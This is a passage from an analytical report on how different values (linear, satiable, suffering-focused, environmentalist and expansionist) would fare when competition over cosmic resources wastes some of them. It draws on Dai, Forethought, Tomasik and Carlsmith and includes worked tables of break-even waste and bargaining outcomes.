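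Naomi could avoid choosing a scale by acting on whichever view she thinks most likely, but if she were 51% confident in a low ceiling, she would then ignore a 49% chance of losing a quarter of everything valuable. She could instead split her resources between the views. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) discusses the idea that people who are unsure should divide their donations among the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to their confidence in each theory. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Naomi could divide her galaxies like this, but the method doesn't work for a yes-or-no choice such as whether to support a world authority.

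### Has the linear view already sold its claim?

Wei Dai suggested in 2014 that if people can settle a disagreement between moral views by bargaining, linear values might already have lost. Dai returned to the idea in *Beyond astronomical waste* (2018).

Scientists once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but our best guess now is that it can support about 10^120 operations. Suppose Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, who is selfish and would like money soon, don't yet know which is true and think the two equally likely. They agree that if the universe turns out to be limited, Tom will give Eve his entire fortune of $1 million, and if it turns out to be vastly larger, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom accepts this deal because he could achieve so much more in the larger universe that an extra $100,000 there matters more to him than everything he owns in the smaller one.

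Dai then applied this to a single person who is unsure about ethics. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that such a person should imagine a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the parliament decides. If the delegates can trade votes, the total utilitarians will do as Tom did and give up their votes in universes as small as ours in return for more votes in larger ones. Since we seem to live in a small universe, the delegates who care little about wasted galaxies should be in charge. By this argument, Naomi should ignore waste even if she is 90% confident in linear values. Forethought mentions similar reasoning as a way to resist its conclusion that linear values should carry more weight.

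Dai raised this as a question and admitted to still caring about the galaxies. One objection is that nobody ever made the deal. Some theories of rational choice recommend keeping an agreement you would have made before you knew the facts, but others hold that an agreement you never made doesn't bind you. Dai took the idea seriously mainly because, without such trades, someone unsure which moral view is right can choose an option that is worse according to every theory she finds plausible.

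Another problem is that people with linear values might want different deals. Some might care about universes in proportion to their size, so that the largest possible ones outweigh all the others. Others might think that what happens in each possible universe matters equally, and so would have no reason to sell their votes in ours. If Naomi thinks the two positions equally plausible, roughly half of the weight she gives to linear values remains after the bargain.

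The outcome also depends on when we imagine the delegates bargaining. In 1910, they would have compared a universe of about one galaxy with one of billions. Delegates with linear values would have traded their votes in the small universe for control of the large one, and we turned out to live in the large one. By this reasoning, Naomi should follow linear values much more closely than her confidence in them would suggest. Delegates bargaining before anyone knew any physics would presumably have considered infinite universes too, but it isn't clear why a deal made then should bind her rather than one made in 1910.

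In the later essay, Dai accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the bargain, and suggested looking for value beyond this universe. For example, if our universe is a simulation inside a much richer one, our descendants might find a way out, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the computer or persuading whoever runs it to release them. Dai proposed that a superintelligence descended from us could spend some of this universe's resources looking for such opportunities and working out whether to take them. Because a philosophical mistake could then lose far more than all the galaxies we can reach, Dai thought it especially important to make our civilisation better at philosophy, and wanted AI systems that could help people correct their errors.

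For someone with linear values who accepts this, the damage from a race depends on how much computing the search needs. If a tenth of the galaxies would be enough, rivals could burn the other nine-tenths with almost no harm to that person's main hope. If the chance of success rose in proportion to computing power, the same race would cut that chance by 90%.

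## People who want both a comfortable life and vast projects

Most people are probably a mixture of Ruth and Daniel. Omar, for example, wants a good home, good food and time with his friends, and a modest amount of wealth gives him nearly all of that. He also wants as many people as possible to live by the customs of his own culture, and more resources would always help with that. His wealth mostly determines whether he would care little about a wasteful race, as Ruth would, or mind the loss of every galaxy, as Daniel would.

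### How wealth changes the balance

Forethought works through a case like Omar's in *Moral public goods are a big deal*. The example has 10 billion people with $10,000 each, and the value of each person's situation to him is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g

Here x is what he spends on basics such as food, shelter and luxuries, y is what he spends on private projects that nobody else values, and g is everyone's total spending on a good they all value, such as new civilisations of happy people.

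Because of the square root, each dollar Omar spends on basics adds less than the one before. The next dollar adds 0.05 after he has spent $100 and 0.025 after he has spent $400. A dollar for his private projects always adds 0.025, so he spends $400 on basics and the other $9,600 on projects. He spends nothing on the shared good, because a dollar there adds a five-billionth as much.

Those spending figures are Forethought's, but the totals and the waste calculations below are this report's own. Omar's spending is worth 260 to him, 20 from basics and 240 from projects. If competition wastes half of everyone's wealth, he still spends $400 on basics but has $4,600 left for projects, so his total falls to 135, a loss of 48%. Someone who wanted only basics, and spent the whole $10,000 on them, would lose 29%.

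The same waste costs Omar more as he gets richer.

| Omar's wealth | Share he spends on basics | Value he loses if competition wastes half |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100% | 29% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 36% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 48% |
| $1 million | 0.04% | 50% |

The wealth at which someone starts spending on projects depends heavily on how strong their linear want is. If Omar cared a hundred times less about his projects, he would spend his first $4 million on basics, rather than just his first $400. Someone could therefore have a linear want all their life without ever being rich enough to act on it. Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey said that $10 million or less would pay for their ideal life, but they might still have projects that could use a galaxy's worth of resources.

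Some people may have no linear want, and they would lose less from waste than people who do. Their extra wealth would go to whichever want has the most slowly diminishing returns. If the value of spending x on that want grew as x^0.9, for example, losing half of a vast fortune would remove about 46% of its value to them.

### What an agreement could make up for

Omar ignores the shared good because his own money buys so little of it. If all 10 billion people agreed to contribute equally, each dollar he gave would mean $10 billion for the shared good and add 0.05 to his total, twice what a dollar adds through his projects. Everyone would then cut their spending on basics to $100 and put the other $9,900 into the shared good, which would receive $99 trillion. These spending figures are again Forethought's. By this report's own calculation, the result is worth 505 to Omar, or 255 if competition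 first wastes half of the wealth.

| Waste | Omar's total, no agreement | Omar's total, with agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 505 |
| 1% | 257.5 | 500 |
| 25% | 197.5 | 380 |
| 50% | 135 | 255 |
| 90% | 35 | 55 |

So the agreement roughly makes up for losing half of everything. It also changes when Omar should prefer divided power to a single controller. Suppose he had a 1 in 10 billion chance of controlling the whole $100 trillion and otherwise got nothing. That chance is worth 250 to him, so without an agreement he should prefer divided power only if it wastes less than 4%. His break-even waste is above zero only because losers of the lottery would go without basics. If the winner gave everybody $400, it would be zero, the same as Daniel's when only his own chances counted. With the agreement, Omar's break-even waste is 51%.

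The example assumes that people value their own projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good, which is close to the least favourable case that Forethought considers. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion only somewhat plausible. At a ratio of a million, 10 billion people who agreed would get 10,000 times as much from each dollar, enough to make up for losing 99.99% of their wealth.

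An agreement might also reduce the waste. If every distant galaxy will be used for the shared good, Omar doesn't care who owns it, so he has no reason to race for it.

Each person would like everyone else to pay for the shared good while he keeps funding his own projects. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs, but then a single refusal blocks it. If the contract needs only 90% of them, each person may hope that enough others will sign without him. In Forethought's model of 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own projects, such a contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

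Larger groups do better if the gains are large enough. When 100 million people value the shared good 0.1% as much as their own projects, the contract takes effect 99% of the time. It takes effect only 0.001% of the time when they value the good 0.001% as much, although each would get $900 of benefit for $1. Advanced technology could make the problem worse, because someone who expected an offer could alter his mind so that he no longer cared about the good, and leave the others to pay for it.

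Forethought has looked less at contracts with several rounds, where people can see who paid before, and for now it prefers governments that can tax. Ideally, it wants many people to share power under one government or a few, which it considers much better than millions of independent colonies that nobody can tax. Distance makes this harder to achieve because, according to Hanson, nobody can influence colonists once they are far enough away.

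People might also make agreements in groups that are too small. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values his nation's good a hundredth as much as his own projects, and the good that all humanity values a hundredth as much as his nation's. If a tenth of the world's 10 billion people share his nationalism, he does ten times better by joining them than by joining a worldwide agreement. But if everyone did this, the ten resulting national blocs would have as much reason to race each other as ten people like Daniel with different goals.

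Omar may not need a contract if he accepts evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that if the universe, or a wider collection of universes, contains vast numbers of people who make decisions much as he does, he can treat his own choice as evidence of theirs. If he funds something they all value, he should expect them to fund it too, and he can't expect to keep his money while they pay. A dictator who accepted the same reasoning would also fund the shared good. Divided power would then lose its main advantage for Omar, and he would have little reason to put up with waste. Forethought stresses that this depends on what people believe about rational choice.

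### People who wouldn't spend like Omar

People today don't seem to respond to prices as Omar does. Forethought notes that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed fraction for good causes, whatever it buys. One way to model this is as a selfish part and an altruistic part of each person bargaining over the budget. Agreements would do nothing for such people, because cheaper shared goods wouldn't make them spend more. The split would also be the same whether one of them owned everything or billions shared it.

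How much they would lose to waste is an open question, because people with very different values can split their wealth in the same fixed proportions. Suppose one person's value is x^0.94 × g^0.06, where g is now his own giving, and another's is the logarithm of that. Both would give away 6% of their wealth, however rich they were. But the first person's value is linear in his wealth, so he loses half of it when his wealth halves. The second loses the same small amount from a halving as he would if he were a thousand times poorer.

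Another exception is people whose private wants are quickly satisfied but who value the shared good linearly. A single controller may fund more of the shared good than many people who can't agree, because one person's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than a hundred people's. In an example made up for this report, 100 people share 20,000 units of resources, and each gets a value of √x + 0.05g, where x is the units that person keeps and g is the units that go to the shared good. The table gives g.

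| Who decides | No waste | 25% waste | 50% waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 19,900 | – | – |
| 100 people, no agreement | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 100 people, with agreement | 19,999 | 14,999 | 9,999 |

Without an agreement, everyone puts 100 units into their own comfort before giving anything. Waste therefore reduces only the shared good, which gets nothing once half of the resources are wasted. With an agreement, the hundred people give slightly more than the controller would when nothing is wasted, but less once waste passes about 0.5%.

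Forethought also describes people whose private wants are fully met by a fixed amount. If each of them puts his own comfort first even when an agreement multiplies his gifts, the controller funds more than they would together, even if competition wastes nothing, because he has only his own wants to satisfy.

This case matters less on a cosmic scale. If 10 billion people each needed a star system for their own comfort, they would use about 5 parts in a trillion of the accessible universe, so a crowd would have almost as much left over for vast projects as a dictator would. The comparison would then depend on how much divided power wasted and whether the dictator cared about the shared good.

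### What the very rich do with their money

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse find very little correlation today between wealth and the proportion that people give, and say that within rich countries it may even be negative. If great wealth made people generous, billionaires, whose ordinary wants are the closest to being fully met, should give away a much larger share than others do.

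Forbes ranks America's 25 biggest donors by lifetime giving, counting money that has actually reached charitable causes, according to ProPakistani (2026). Together they have given $275 billion. Seventeen of them have given away more than 10% of their wealth, but only one of the 12 richest Americans, Warren Buffett, has, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 25 were chosen for how much they gave.

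A fortune can also grow faster than its owner gives it away. Fortune (2026) reported that MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from the company's founder, has donated more than $26 billion and is still worth nearly $37 billion.

A better test is whether people who publicly promised to give have done so. Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to donate most of their wealth, and the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research group, has checked how many did. Fortune (2025) reported that only one living couple among the original signers of 2010, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had kept the promise. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune.

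MacAskill and Moorhouse take the overall pattern as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth won't raise the share that people spend on others. It is weaker evidence about whether the rich have linear wants, because people with very different wants can appear in the figures as having given little. A founder who keeps his shares may think of the company as his vast project, and would then resemble Omar before any agreement, with a strong reason to race for galaxies. Another billionaire may have more money than he can think of uses for, and would resemble Ruth.

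Today's fortunes may also be too small to settle the matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the people who make the important decisions after advanced AI to be millions or billions of times richer than people are now. New technology would give them new ways to spend on themselves.

### Wanting to be ahead

Some wants depend on what other people have. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Economists use the term "positional goods" for things that people value by comparison. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the $50,000 income.

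They don't feel this way about everything. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine he expected rank to matter most for things other people can see, such as cars and summer homes, and hardly at all for clothespins. People may also give up less in a real choice than they say they would in an imaginary one. But even a minority who felt this way about galaxies could do a lot of damage.

Suppose Greta cares only about her share of everything that anyone owns. If competition destroys half of every holding, her share stays the same, so by her own values she has lost nothing. She is indifferent between a sure 1% of a divided world and a 1% chance of controlling all of it, whether competition destroys 1% or 90% of every holding.

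Greta would still race, and harder than Daniel. In Dai's toy contest for a second galaxy, two Daniels each spend half of what they own. If two Gretas play, each also gains from the other's losses. By this report's own calculation, each can improve her share by outspending the other until both have spent everything they own. They finish with half a galaxy each, and d is 50%, twice what it is for two Daniels.

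Both Gretas end up level, as they would have if neither had spent anything, so a treaty would gain them nothing unless they wanted something besides rank. Everyone else would have good reason to want the Gretas bound by a treaty, but could offer them only a higher rank.

Most people who care about rank probably care about other things too, and they can seek rank in contests that use hardly any resources, such as tennis or video games. Someone still has to lose each contest, but if people care most about the ones they are good at, many can feel that they are ahead. Drexler's hope that great wealth would weaken the wish to outdo the neighbours depends on something like this happening.

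### Selling the distant galaxies

Ruth would probably sell her distant galaxies to people with linear wants, as in MacAskill's auction. She prefers resources near home and dislikes risk, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list other differences that would make both sides want to trade. For example, some people may want rocky planets they can live on, or goods they can enjoy soon.

The sale requires her to stay satiable once she is rich. Omar would stop being a willing seller once he had met his ordinary needs, because he would want the distant galaxies for his projects. Trade between two people with different linear wants usually gains them little. If each owns a galaxy, finding a use that suits both could at most double what they have. A hundredfold gain would require a use that was nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values at once. People who agree on almost everything may gain the least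 from trading with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but worship different gods. Each could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other.

The timing of the sale also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if people bargained now, those with mixed wants might be content with the goods that satisfy them quickly, whereas once they were rich they would want much more. Under Forethought's formula, when Omar is spending only $4 on basics, another dollar there is worth as much to him as $10 for his projects, so he would sell $10 of distant claims for $1 now. Once he is spending $400 on basics, he would want $10 for the same claims. An early market might therefore sell the galaxies cheaply to the few people who already wanted them, and many sellers might regret it later.

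For Ruth to have something to sell, other people would also have to recognise a claim to a galaxy that nobody had yet reached, and keep recognising it for billions of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove the need for buyer and seller to trust each other. Ruth would also need to be confident that the buyers would leave her star alone once they were far more powerful than she was.

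If those contracts held, the sale could prevent the race, since nobody would burn a galaxy to reach another that already had a recognised owner. If Ruth could sell only resources she already held, the sale might make the race worse. In Dai's contest with ten holders, two racers who each own a tenth of a galaxy burn all of it, and d is 10%. If the eight contented holders first sell them nearly everything, each racer has about half a galaxy and burns half of it, and d rises to about 25%.

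## Those who mainly want to prevent suffering or keep space untouched

Ruth, Daniel, Naomi and Omar all want resources so that somebody can use them. Sofia mainly wants as little suffering as possible, and Hugo mainly wants planets, stars and galaxies left as they are. The fraction of resources that rivals burn is a poor measure of what either of them loses. If rivals burn an empty galaxy, Sofia loses nothing, because nobody there was suffering. Hugo loses that galaxy and also every galaxy that rivals settle without burning.

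### Suffering and waste

Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Sofia holds a strict version, on which happy lives elsewhere never make up for miserable ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* describes a future with 10^35 happy individuals that also comes to contain 10^25 unhappy ones. Daniel would think this future superb because only one individual in 10 billion is unhappy, but Sofia would be alarmed by the number of unhappy individuals, which is more than a quadrillion times the number of people alive today.

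She needs few resources herself, and most of what she cares about happens in galaxies that other people control. Tomasik (2013) points out in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that people like her want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything.

Suppose competition wastes a fraction d of the accessible galaxies and a fraction h of the remaining ones are full of suffering. Suffering then fills (1 − d)h of the accessible galaxies. If h stays the same, more waste means less suffering.

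But h probably wouldn't stay the same, because the rivalry that uses up galaxies also gives people reasons to cause suffering, for example through war or forced labour. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with an extremely effective but painful method. An owner without rivals could use a gentler, slower one. At Hanson's frontier, where colonies have no spare resources, a colony that refused the painful method would fall behind.

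### Threats

Threats may be the worst of these dangers, because the person making one needs the suffering to be as bad as possible in the victim's eyes. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he thinks worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both sides prefer the deal to no deal.

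Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values or to stop doing something good. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these threats, because threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives her more leverage with the same resources. Sofia cares mostly about preventing such harms, which makes her an obvious target.

If Bob always gave in to Alice's threats, she would never have to carry one out, but he would lose most of his resources. If he never gave in and Alice knew it, she would gain nothing by threatening him. The suffering happens when Alice has committed to carrying out a threat and wrongly expects Bob to give in.

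How much this matters depends on how heavily someone weighs suffering against happiness. Let t be the fraction of resources that people use to carry out threats, and w the weight of a galaxy of suffering relative to a galaxy of happiness. If people use everything else well, the future is worth

(1 − t) − wt

With t at 1% and w at 100, the value is −0.01, so the threats outweigh all the good in the other 99% of the universe. Even a one-in-ten chance of this outcome would lower the expected value of the future by about 10%.

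Allowing for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. At a weight of 10, using 1% of resources for threats would reduce the future's value by about 11%, which is serious but far from ruinous. The weight could also be high if intense suffering takes fewer resources to produce than equally intense happiness.

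A single controller would have nobody left to threaten, except perhaps aliens. A divided world would need laws against threats, and these would be hard to write. Existing laws forbid many kinds of blackmail, but it is legal to ask for money and say you will be sad if you don't get it. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that rival groups would agree on which threats to ban, or keep to the agreement. They also say they haven't studied threats in depth and little public research exists, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

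### Counting good and bad separately

Naomi thinks the value of happy lives has a ceiling, but she also has to decide how to count suffering. *No Easy Eutopia* compares two ways of doing this. Let g be the amount of good in the future, b the amount of bad, and v a function that levels off as the amount of good rises. The first way counts good and bad together and values the future at v(g − b), while the second counts them separately and values it at v(g) + v(−b).

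To see the difference, let v(x) be x/(x + 1) for x units of good, as for Ruth, and −x/(x + 1) for x units of bad. The choice is between 10 units of good with 1 unit of bad, and 5 units of good with no bad.

| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Counted together | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counted separately | 0.41 | 0.83 |

If happiness and misery are counted together, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them is no better than extinction, but adding one happy society around a single star would bring it more than halfway to ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this strange, and think counting them separately is perhaps the least implausible option for someone who believes in a ceiling on value.

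Separate counting makes a nearly perfect future very hard to reach. Suppose that people settle all 10^22 stars in the accessible universe and use the resources of all but one for good. The remaining star's worth goes to bad things. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that

- the ceiling applies to what humanity adds to the universe, not to the universe as a whole
- one star system of happy people is at least halfway to the ceiling
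- bad things count as heavily as good ones, so one star system of misery is at least halfway to an equally distant floor.

The good side is then worth almost 1 and the bad side −0.5 or worse, so the total is below 0.5. That future isn't "mostly great", their term for one that achieves more than half the value of the best feasible future. One part in 10^22 of today's global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

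The figure depends heavily on the second assumption. If getting halfway to the ceiling took a million star systems, doing the same damage would take a million star systems of misery, or one part in 10^16. Someone who counts good and bad separately must also decide whether to count whole lives or moments. If they count lives, a happy person with a toothache adds only to the good side. If they count moments, every toothache adds to the bad side, and no large civilisation could plausibly keep its total of bad moments below one star's worth.

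If people used even 1% of resources to carry out threats, the bad in the future would be as close to its lower limit as the good is to its upper limit, so the future would be worth about zero. If the bad had no lower limit, the future would be far worse than extinction.

Waste can improve the result. Suppose rivals burn 90% of all stars, and one part in 10^22 of the rest still goes to bad uses. The value of good uses hardly changes, because 10^21 stars are plenty. Bad uses shrink to a tenth of a star, and the value of the future rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. If competition also made bad uses ten times as large a share of the remaining stars, the gain would disappear.

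### Why suffering reducers might still compromise

If rivalry leads to threats and forced labour, Sofia might want her own side to take control of everything. Tomasik, who also mainly wants to reduce suffering, argues that she would usually do better to negotiate than to fight for total control.

In one of his examples, two groups race to build the first AI system powerful enough to take over the accessible universe. Deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the painful deaths of animals. Animal welfarists want to drastically reduce wild animal suffering, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each.

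Now suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulations of wildlife without the suffering. Tomasik guesses that both sides might score this at about 60. Both gain because the ecologists care most about diversity and large animals, while the welfarists care about the number of victims.

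The weaker side can gain from a deal too. In Tomasik's calculation, if the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, a deal gives them about 88 instead of 80 and gives the welfarists about 34 instead of 20. The calculation assumes a curve of possible deals and uses a standard bargaining rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains.

Tomasik recognises that the argument has limits. Two sides gain nothing by compromising if they want exactly opposite things and are indifferent to risk. Some people become less willing to give up a sacred value when offered money for it, and some would not accept robots in place of wolves.

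A deal also has to hold across enormous distances. Representatives from all over the Virgo Supercluster would need about 110 million years to meet in the middle and report back. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Each galaxy could contain members of every faction, who would monitor each other. But the settlers' goals would also have to stay the same for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to ensure.

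Sofia could also pay people to stop causing suffering, as Tomasik suggests. Suppose owners use painful methods in 10% of galaxies, and painless methods would need 2% more resources. Compensating them all for switching would take 0.2% of all resources, a fifth of what Sofia's side would have if it owned 1% of all galaxies. If competition destroyed 90% of every holding, the compensation needed would shrink in the same proportion as her side's wealth, so she could still cover it. However, some owners might adopt painful methods as a threat, just to be paid to stop.

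### What Sofia could expect from a single controller

Suppose that competition wastes 25% of accessible galaxies and that 2% of the rest, or 1.5% of the total, end up full of suffering. Suppose also that a single controller would waste nothing. Nine out of ten possible controllers would prevent almost all suffering, while the tenth would be indifferent to it and use painful labour in 10% of galaxies. On average, a single controller would fill about 1% of galaxies with suffering, which is less than under competition, so Sofia should prefer a single controller.

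| Waste d | Suffering under divided power, if h is 2% | Average under a single controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 1% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1% |

Sofia's break-even waste here is 50%. It is the least waste that would make her choose divided power, whereas Daniel's was the most he would accept under it. But if a race that wasted 90% of resources also raised h from 2% to 20%, suffering would fill 2% of the universe and she should again prefer the controller.

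Her choice also depends on how cruelty is distributed among powerholders. If one in 100 were a sadist, sadists would own about 1% of a divided universe, and a sole controller chosen at random would have a 1% chance of being a sadist, so neither arrangement is better on average. Dividing power is better for Sofia if neighbours can restrain the sadists, or if cruel people are especially likely to seize sole control, as Forethought's point about selection effects suggests they might be.

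### People who want space left as it is

Hugo's views come from environmental ethics. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, describes how Woodruff Sullivan extended the idea that species have value in themselves to include planets and moons. Sullivan sees each as one of "nature's projects", which people should not harm physically or biologically. He thinks we don't know enough to improve a planet such as Mars, and that trying would ruin it for science forever.

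Likavčan is sceptical of treating space as an untouched wilderness. He sees the Solar System as a busy construction site that life on Earth belongs to, and argues that conserving a place is one way of shaping it. He prefers practical rules for exploration to absolute ones.

How much Hugo loses in a race depends on how strict he is. In Noema's *Does Space Need Environmentalists?*, a space environmentalist named Capper asks whether it would be a tragedy if people marred Saturn's rings forever. Someone who cares mainly about such places could be content with a small part of the universe, as long as it included them. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes a version of Sullivan's ethics that protects objects in proportion to how unusual they are. On that view, people could destroy millions of similar barren planets if a few of each kind survived.

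*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes a stricter rule, that people develop one-eighth of the Solar System and leave the rest alone. It argues that this is less restrictive than it sounds, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is still an enormous amount. If the same rule applied to the accessible universe, a race that burned 25% of it would use twice the allowance before anybody settled a galaxy.

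Suppose that Hugo is stricter still, and values each untouched galaxy equally. To him an unused galaxy is the best outcome, and a galaxy full of Daniel's happy lives is as bad as a burned one. If competition burns a fraction d and people use a fraction u of what remains, his loss is

d + (1 − d)u

Suppose a tenth of all people have linear wants, and one in ten of those wants space untouched. If the people without linear wants sell their distant galaxies, Hugo's side buys 10% of them and its rivals use the other 90%. With 25% waste, only 7.5% of the galaxies stay untouched, so he loses 92.5% of the value he would get if they all did. With 1% waste, he would still lose about 90%.

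He would do far better with a single controller chosen at random. There would be a 90% chance of someone like Ruth, who has no use for distant galaxies, and a 1% chance of someone like Hugo, so on average 91% of distant galaxies would stay untouched. Even if competition wasted nothing, a divided world would leave him only 10%.

This assumes that a controller with no use for the galaxies would leave them alone. A slight preference for happy lives might lead an easygoing controller to help Daniel, but it would be a disaster for Hugo. The winner of a real struggle for control might also want galaxies much more than most people do.

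Hugo would have trouble keeping even his own galaxies untouched. In Hanson's model, colonists own whatever they reach first, so Hugo would have to land probes in each galaxy to keep others out, and perhaps dismantle some of its planets to build defences. Today's rules treat far smaller intrusions as contamination. Likavčan reports that NASA requires the hardware it lands on Mars to carry fewer than 500,000 bacterial spores at launch.

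If a majority with no interest in distant space voted to ban settling it, as Daniel feared, Hugo would get nearly everything he wants. Sofia would probably support the ban too, as long as the unsettled galaxies had no suffering animals in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, the only good future may be one that keeps most of the accessible universe as a permanent nature preserve.

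Hugo might not need a ban if advanced civilisations lost interest in expanding. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) argues that the urge to spread comes from biological evolution and would fade in a civilisation of digital minds. Such a civilisation would try to use its home system more efficiently, and could get at least ten times as much energy from the gravity of a dead star as from the star's natural fusion. It could watch the rest of the galaxy through small probes. But as with Vallstrom's similar suggestion, a few powers that kept expanding would be enough to prevent the outcome Hugo wants.

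## AI systems with open-ended goals, and groups that value expansion itself

Two kinds of powers might keep expanding after everyone else had stopped, and they would look alike from the outside. One is an AI system with an arbitrary goal that it can never finish, such as making as many paperclips as possible, a stock example that Bostrom introduced in 2003. Its values are linear in resources because a second galaxy would yield as many paperclips as the first. The other is the expansionist, who wants to spread and consume resources as an end in itself.

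If rivals burn a quarter of all galaxies, the paperclip AI loses a quarter of what it could have had, just as Daniel does, but the expansionist loses nothing because it wants galaxies to burn. Strictly speaking, the galaxies the expansionist burns aren't waste, since it values burning them, but Daniel and the paperclip AI can't use them either way.

### Races that an agreement can stop

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people often confuse two problems with competition. The first is that it can leave every side worse off, as when colonists burn resources to outrun each other or two countries build up arsenals because each fears the other's. Every side would rather stop, so an agreement they all trust can solve the problem. Carlsmith is optimistic about such agreements, partly because better technology may make commitments easier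 to trust.

At other times, competition favours some values over others, and an agreement doesn't help because the winners like things as they are. Carlsmith's main example is an expansionist, which he calls a "locust", though he came to regret the word during the talk because it makes these beings sound like pests.

In Dai's toy contest, each player owns half of one galaxy and can burn any part of it to win a larger share of a second galaxy. An expansionist burns its whole half because it loses nothing by doing so. The table gives original calculations of how Daniel does against each kind of rival.

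| Daniel's situation | What Daniel burns | What Daniel finishes with |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a paperclip AI | 0 | 1 galaxy |
| Race against a paperclip AI | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Race against an expansionist, playing his best reply | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Race against an expansionist, burning as much as it does | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Daniel might still make a deal with some expansionists. In the third row, the expansionist consumes about 1.21 galaxies in all, and the 0.21 that Daniel spends benefits neither of them. If the expansionist cares only about how much it consumes, both gain from a treaty that gives it 1.3 galaxies and Daniel 0.7. If it values speed or the race itself, Daniel has little to offer.

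### Copying the winner

Many people who expect good values to keep up with competing values rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano brought into debates about AI. The name comes from a proof that in some board games, such as Hex, the second player has no sure way to win, because the first player could make a spare move and then use the same method. The assumption is that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage in shaping the future, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals.

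Daniel's plan to race first and make happy lives later assumes that he can roughly keep his share of resources during the race. This assumption holds well against a paperclip AI. If he starts with a tenth of all resources, he can expect to finish with about a tenth of whatever is left.

The assumption fails in the last row of the table. Daniel keeps his half of the second galaxy by copying the expansionist, but he uses up everything he started with and finishes with less than if he had let the expansionist pull ahead.

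Carlsmith lists other ways for it to fail, and several would affect the value holders considered earlier. Sofia can't copy a rival whose methods cause suffering, because avoiding suffering is her whole aim. Ruth has to protect fragile human bodies, while a rival made of machines does not. Someone who refuses to lie or steal is at a disadvantage against someone who will do both. Another holder might not care whether its descendants keep its values, so it wouldn't have to spend resources making sure they do. A commenter on the talk added that a race to launch probes would hurt anyone who wanted to think carefully before leaving.

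Carlsmith admits that the argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose whichever rival would beat good values. A real competitor might have scruples of its own, or fragile bodies to protect. So the worry depends on whether anything is likely to produce a rival that values expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith suspects that competition pushes groups toward such values, because a group that starts to value growth for its own sake spends less on anything else and so grows faster.

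He thinks a future full of expansionists might still have value. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outthink each other, and perhaps any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. But he thinks such a future could plausibly be very bad, so people shouldn't simply let it happen. They could ban the creation of expansionists or limit who may settle space, but either would require a degree of control that he also finds frightening.

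### If space is easier to defend than to attack

One reply is that expansionists couldn't take much from anyone already settled. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours the defender at perhaps 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about expansionists would lose about 20% of the value of the future. The commenter agreed that people would need serious safeguards in worlds where attackers had the advantage.

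The case for defence rests mainly on distance. An attacker has to cross millions of light years, slow down on arrival, and then fight an owner who has a whole galaxy's resources close at hand. But the most efficient way to collect a star's energy may be to build huge structures that can't dodge an incoming weapon. An owner who gave those up for safety would collect less energy even if no one attacked.

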